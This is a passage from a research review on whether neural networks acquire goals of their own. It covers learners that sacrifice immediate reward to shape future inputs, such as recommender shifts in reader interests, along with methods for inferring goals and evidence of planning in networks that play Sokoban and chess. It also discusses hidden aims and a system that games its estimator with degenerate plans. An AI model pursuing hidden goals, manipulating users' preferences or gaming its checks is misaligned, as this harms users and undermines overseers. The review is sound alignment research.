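| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more on this move but lowers the reward on the next move by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages $-1/2$. Krueger and colleagues used a learning algorithm that counts only the immediate reward, so it should learn to defect, and it nearly always did.

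They then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. The rewards and the inner algorithm stayed the same, but with large populations the learners often came to cooperate. Cooperating raises a learner's own next reward, so the outer loop tends to copy learners that cooperate. In a second test, the learner had to predict two random numbers that each average zero. Predicting slightly more than 0.5 for one of them adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but it removes all the variation in the other number at the next step. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent did not exploit this, but adding population-based training often led them to do so.

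Krueger and colleagues could mostly prevent both effects by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner received the benefit of its sacrifice. Swapping environments didn't work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training made the predictions more accurate but also changed the readers' interests faster. Among equally accurate learners, population-based training increased these changes only when accuracy was above 60%.

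In the prisoner's dilemma, each learner's entire policy is one number that sets its probability of defecting. That number can't represent a belief about the next move or a comparison of outcomes, so the outer loop did not give the learners a long-term goal. The outer loop selected over a longer horizon, and the learners acquired at most a habit that suits that horizon.

In one variant, the cause was clearly a mistaken estimate. Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning, which estimates the reward for each action, with no outer loop and no weight on future rewards. The agent still learned to cooperate 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs. An agent that keeps repeating the same move mostly sees cooperation rewarded with 0 and defection with $-1/2$, so cooperation can look at least as good as defection. If both previous moves were equally common, the averages would be $-1/2$ for cooperating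 and 0 for defecting. Experience with a balanced mix of previous moves would therefore correct this agent, but more of the same experience might not.

These experiments concern weights that an outer loop selects while the learners are still training, so they aren't direct evidence about frozen learners. But the same pressure exists in meta-training, and it can produce a frozen bandit network that gives up reward on early pulls and earns more on later ones. A researcher could test whether this network has a long-term goal by showing it, in a form it has learned to interpret, that another player will receive the later rewards. The network should then stop giving up early reward if it was doing so for its own later gain, and continue if it was doing so out of habit.

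In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) expect feedback between models and their own data to strengthen as AI systems gain influence. But they consider research on the subject too preliminary to build into their argument, and the simulated recommender is too simple to show how large the effect would be in practice.

### When learning breaks down

Sometimes the learner stops doing anything sensible. When Shah and colleagues turned the sphere-visiting agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. They don't count this as goal misgeneralization, because the agent no longer does any task well. This kind of failure also lowers the agent's score less in this environment. An agent that does nothing or moves at random usually ends with a total of 0 or 1, while one that competently follows the anti-expert ends far below zero.

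Yadlowsky and colleagues found a breakdown in pure prediction and showed how it differs from a wrong prior. They trained one network on straight lines, another on waves, and a third on both, then gave each of them examples from a blend of a line and a wave, which none had seen in training. The line-only network roughly fitted the best straight line, as a learner that considers only lines should. The network trained on both could have chosen the nearest line or wave. Its predictions were reasonable when one part of the blend dominated, but when the two parts contributed about equally, its predictions were erratic and had little to do with the examples.

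Rare tasks had a similar effect. The training waves had an average frequency of 1, and only about 100 of the billion training sequences had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The networks performed well on fairly uncommon frequencies but failed on extremely rare ones. Yadlowsky and colleagues also tried to train a version that handled numbers as tokens, as a language model does, but they couldn't get its loss to fall much, so it is unclear how far these results apply to language.

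The test is of little use in a breakdown, because no simple combination of beliefs and aims predicts what the learner does. An observer may also mistake a failure to learn for an aim. When Bhoopchand and colleagues trained an agent without the expert bot, it learned to avoid the spheres. They attribute this to poor exploration. The agent never discovered how the orders work, and staying away from the spheres avoided the penalties. An observer who saw only the behaviour could take it for an aversion to spheres.

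### Errors that no amount of evidence removes

Persistent errors can have causes other than a strange prior or a wrong aim. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) proves that some errors remain even with unlimited data and perfect optimization. In one example, a patient's pain can have any value between 0 and 1, but the patient reports it on a ten-point scale. Everyone within the same tenth gives the same report, so even with data from more patients, the best possible estimate has an error variance of $0.1^2/12$, or about 0.0008.

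In another example, a safety rule caps the probability a system can give that a case is urgent. If the true probability is 0.9 and the cap is 0.6, the system will output 0.6 however much it learns. The error remains even if the system's internal estimate is correct and its purpose is exactly what the doctor wants. From its answers alone, the system would seem to prefer playing down emergencies.

A bandit network without its reward input has a version of the first problem, because a thousand more pulls would not help it. Without that input, a network that pursued payouts would look the same as one that avoided them.

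## How could one tell whether a network has a goal of its own?

The objection that nostalgebraist raised about the linear attention layer also applies to goals. For any program, one can invent a reward that it maximises, such as 1 for whatever it does and 0 for anything else. If this were enough for having a goal, every network would have one, and saying that a network has a goal would tell us nothing about it.

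His remedy was to call something an optimizer only if it can adapt to a change of objective. On this view, a real objective is one that someone can change without changing the mechanism that optimizes for it. Sorg's simulated bird meets this standard because its planner worked unchanged with whatever internal reward the designers gave it.

A test that gives a network a new goal must limit how much of the network is edited, because any program can serve any objective if all of it can be rewritten. Even a small edit can be uninformative. A bandit network that compares expected payouts would seek failures after one change of sign, but so would the habit "repeat the last arm if it paid, otherwise switch" if its two cases were swapped. A better test would install a goal for which the network has no ready-made habit, such as getting equally many payouts from each arm. A network that predicts outcomes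 and scores them could pursue this goal once it had the new score, whereas the habit has no scoring step to replace. Failing the test would be weaker evidence than passing it, since a network could compare outcomes by a criterion spread through all its weights, which a small edit might not replace.

Nobody knows in advance where a trained network would store an objective, or whether it has one. Researchers therefore try to infer a reward from the network's choices, measure how well a proposed goal predicts those choices, or look inside the network for a stored objective they can edit.

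### Inferring a reward from choices

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a reward function $R$ together with a planner $p$, which turns the reward into a policy $\pi = p(R)$. An observer sees only the policy and has to work out both parts. Suppose a network has learned that the left arm of a bandit pays out 80% of the time and the right arm 20%, and it pulls the left arm. At least three explanations fit:

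| Reward for a payout | Planner | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take the highest expected reward | Left |
| −1 | Take the lowest expected reward | Left |
| 0 | Pull left whatever the reward is | Left |

Some ambiguities about rewards are harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which behavior is best. Others can be resolved with more observations, such as seeing how the agent responds to a blue door, which can distinguish "reach a door" from "reach something red". The ambiguity in the table is worse because more observations can't resolve it. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every possible situation.

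The first two explanations predict the same pulls but differ on what would count as helping the network. Someone who wanted to give it more of what it pursues would supply payouts under the first explanation and withhold them under the second. Armstrong and Mindermann are concerned with AI systems that infer what people want and act on it, where choosing the wrong explanation could be very harmful.

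Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour does not reliably identify its reward. Each explanation pairs a reward with a planner that turns the reward into a policy, so it has to contain enough information to produce that policy. The explanation with zero reward contains hardly anything else, so it is among the simplest. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner gives an explanation about as simple as the original. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program, which depends on the programming language, and they concede that someone could rig a language to favour the sensible answer. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about the reward or the planner that cannot be learned from behaviour.

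Researchers can also examine a network's internals. If changing an internal estimate of the left arm's payouts changes which arm the network pulls, then the planner in the third row is the wrong description of the network. It is harder to separate the first two rows this way, because a stored $-1$ with a circuit that picks the lowest number leads to the same choice as a stored 1 with a circuit that picks the highest.

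### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Instead of asking which goal a system has, one can propose a goal and ask how much it helps to predict the system's behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, base a measure on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so is useful for predicting it. For a single decision $d$ in situation $s$, with a proposed utility $U$, they predict

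$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s])}{\sum_{d'}\exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d', s])}.$$

At $\beta = 0$ this predicts random choices, and as $\beta$ grows it gives the best choice a higher probability. The measure is the average log-probability of the system's actual choices under the best-fitting $\beta$, minus what random guessing would score.

In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, and it can see which end. A mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores $\log 2$, or 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always goes left is just as predictable, but if the cheese is equally likely to be at either end, it scores 0 for the goal of getting cheese, because knowing where the cheese is doesn't help predict where the mouse will go.

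The same mouse scores 0.69 for the goal of going left. So the measure doesn't by itself answer the triviality objection. A researcher who picks the utility after seeing the behaviour can always get a perfect score for a system that doesn't act at random. The score is informative only if the researcher limits the candidate utilities beforehand, for example to those that depend on whether the mouse gets the cheese.

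A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely it is that the mouse's success or failure is an accident. They mention that one could make the score negative for behaviour that does worse than chance. The measure also gives a table of responses the same score as a planner that makes the same choices. That is reasonable for predicting behaviour, but it means the score can't establish that a network has an inner goal.

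In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no such measure is objective. If there is no cheese in the maze, wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other. They admit that the measure gives random wandering a score of 0 here, which seems right, but object that it gives all other behaviour 0 too. They also ask whether the mouse's goal is this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. And if a second mouse competes for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other expects it to do, so the best move quickly becomes too complicated to compute.

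The most serious question seems to be what exactly the goal is, because one can always add detail to a goal without changing any choice seen so far. The score is therefore relative to a proposed goal. Two researchers who agree on the environment and the utility will still calculate the same number, though they may disagree about which goals were worth proposing.

A language model that fails at a task may simply be unable to do it, so *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines goal-directedness by how far a model uses the abilities it has. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, the method estimates those abilities in controlled tests, then works out the best performance they would allow on a larger task. Most of the models tested, from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, fell short of that performance. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness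 in Language Model Agents* (2026) changed an agent's environment in controlled ways. The agent coped with changes that kept the difficulty the same, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour.

These tests measure how persistently a model pursues a goal that somebody has given it. A model that pursues whatever goal is in its prompt would do very well on them, and also pass nostalgebraist's test, without having a goal of its own.

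### Editing a plan in Sokoban

The most direct evidence comes from networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The networks are recurrent and receive the whole board as input. Researchers trained them with model-free reinforcement learning, which supplies no model of the game or planning procedure. But such a network solves more puzzles if it can process the opening position for a few extra steps before moving, which suggests that it uses the time to plan.

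In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the activations for each square of the board. One probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto the square, and the other predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Both did far better than probes given only the board. Drawn as arrows, their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and some changed when they ran into an obstacle.

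To test whether the network uses these routes, Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short and a long route to the same solution. Each probe has a direction in activation space for each of its answers. They added the direction for "never" to squares on the short route, and the direction for the first step of the long route to the square where it begins. When they edited the last layer, the player took the long route in 98.8% of trials, compared with 27.8% for random directions of similar size. In puzzles about the route of a box, the rates were 80.6% and 4.1%.

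So the network has a plan that affects what it does. But the edits changed the route without changing the purpose, since a trial counted as a success only if the network also solved the puzzle.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, made similar edits on hard puzzles that the network can't solve greedily. Editing a box's planned direction worked 82.5% of the time in the best case, when they could try any alternative direction that didn't obviously ruin the puzzle. When they stopped editing, the network usually formed and followed a better plan. This is some evidence of an inner goal, because a network that only carried out a stored route would have had no goal to return to.

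They also tried to edit the network's prediction of which target it would fill next. This worked at most 13.2% of the time, so they had probably not found anything the network uses to choose between targets. They also could not find any record of how good each plan was. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network improves a single plan rather than generating several and picking the best.

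Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) gave a different account of the same network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They found that individual channels of its activations stand for pushes in a particular direction, with one value for every square. Erasing the memory of the 59 channels that hold paths lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while erasing that of the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. The weights extend each path one square at a time. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it. Where two paths for a box conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. When the researchers removed the connections between "down" and "right" in a puzzle with two equally good paths, both paths stayed active.

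Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the strengths of these paths work like estimates of value and that the network is therefore a mesa-optimizer with agentic behaviour. They also say that its values differ from its training reward, which subtracted 0.1 for every step. The path strengths don't record length. The network usually takes the shorter path because that path connects a box to a target sooner and then suppresses the longer one. They used this explanation to make the network take the longer of two paths.

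This is the strongest published case so far in this report for a mesa-optimizer in the original sense, but it depends on treating path strength as an objective.

Some of the strength doesn't depend on outcomes, because the network also has a built-in bias towards certain directions that breaks ties. Nobody has yet made the network use the same mechanism for a different goal, such as pushing boxes onto plain floor. That would require changing what the network does with targets once it has located them. Writing a false target into the channels that hold target locations might only give the network a wrong belief about the board.

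### Looking ahead in chess

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network from Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine that normally combines the network with a hand-written search. The network had not been trained for research. They removed the search and kept the network, a transformer with 109 million parameters that takes in one position and gives a probability for each legal move. They selected 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version doesn't, since these positions are the most likely to need looking ahead.

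In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight, Black has to take it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on another square. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about the rook's square. Jenner and colleagues tested this by replacing the activations for one square with activations from a slightly altered position. Across the puzzles, doing this for the square of the player's second move lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the altered one and the destination of the first move, the largest drop was only 0.55, which would reduce 50% to about 37%.

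They also found an attention head that often carries information from the square of the later move to the square of the first. Setting a single number in that head to zero lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe predicted the later move from the activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

This is good evidence of look-ahead, but an inner goal also requires a criterion for preferring one future to another. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines of play. Cruz (2025) reports in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that it does consider more than one line, and that it processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead. But the network learned by predicting the results of an earlier model's search, so, like Laskin's transformer,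 it might represent good moves because a good player would make them.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) applies the same tests to puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", and concludes that learned priors can override look-ahead in deciding the move. Finding a planning mechanism inside a network is therefore not enough to predict what the network will do.

### Planning without learning from the input

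The chess network almost certainly doesn't learn in context. The original version also received earlier positions, but Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned it to work without them, so nothing carries over from one move to the next. If an opponent falls into the same trap in ten games, the network will play the eleventh no differently from the first. Jenner and colleagues call learning in context "algorithmically quite distinct" from look-ahead.

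The Sokoban network is a less clear case, because it has a memory and its plans improve while its weights are frozen. In Bush's experiment, the plans became more accurate over five steps in which the player stood still. The board didn't change during those steps, so the network received no new examples or feedback and was doing more computation on the same information. There is also little to learn about the task, since the rules are the same in every puzzle and the whole board is visible. A researcher could test whether the network learns by changing a rule, such as by making boxes slide two squares, and seeing whether its plans adjust after a few pushes.

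Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet, which has no recurrent memory. Planning therefore doesn't seem to require a learned learning rule, and the linear attention layer could fit a regression without planning.

### Are goals things inside a network?

Hubinger and colleagues define a mesa-optimizer by an objective that it represents explicitly, so on their account one could find a goal in the network. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) reject what they call "goal realism", the view that goals underlie and explain behaviour. They think a network learns many heuristics that different situations activate, and that people describe the resulting behaviour as pursuing a goal.

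They reject the argument that AI systems are likely to have hidden aims because more possible systems have such aims than lack them. They reply that the number of possibilities doesn't determine their probability. If it did, networks would nearly always memorise their training data and fail on anything new, which they don't. Belrose later explained that the attack on goal realism was a fallback, for readers who think one may still count possible *goals* in this way. So their main argument doesn't depend on whether goals are real.

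One reason given for doubting goal realism is that a network with a separate, replaceable goal would have to keep information that is useless for its present goal, and training usually rewards specialisation. This is a good reason not to expect a fully general planner that can be given any goal, but a weaker reason to expect no separate parts at all. Evolution selected whole animals, yet they have distinct organs, and the Sokoban network has distinct channels for paths and for targets.

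Belrose and Pope also argue that an inner objective might not matter much even if there were one. They imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for $N$ plans for an operation, estimates the chance that each will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The system's behaviour also depends on which plans the language model tends to suggest, so one shouldn't conclude that its goal is to avoid lawsuits. With a very large $N$, they expect it to find plans that fool the estimator, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, but they don't expect it to blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery.

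The example shows that an objective doesn't predict behaviour on its own, and the chess network's overridden look-ahead may be a real case of something similar. But the objective still matters. If engineers replaced the estimate of lawsuits with an estimate of cost, the language model would suggest the same plans, but the system would choose different ones. The replacement would have no effect if $N$ were one, because there would be only one plan to choose from, but it could have a large effect if $N$ were a thousand.

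One can also agree that goals must reduce to something simpler without reducing them to behaviour. A goal might be a pattern in a network's machinery, as a program's sorting order is, so two networks that behave alike could have different goals. Belrose and Pope would answer that real representations are too fuzzy to have precise contents. They discuss a frog that snaps at flies, which one could equally describe as snapping at small black dots, and argue that evolution only needed the frog to behave well in the situations it was likely to meet. The same is true of training, but this gives little reassurance about situations that were unlikely in training, where the two descriptions can predict different behaviour.

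The Sokoban network gives some support to both sides. Its behavior suggests that it aims to put boxes on targets and to do so quickly. Its preference for short routes fits Belrose and Pope's account, because Taufeeque's group found no value for length inside the network, only paths that grow at a fixed speed. The aim of reaching targets fits Hubinger's account better, because the network marks the targets, builds paths back from them, and makes a new plan after someone disturbs the old one.
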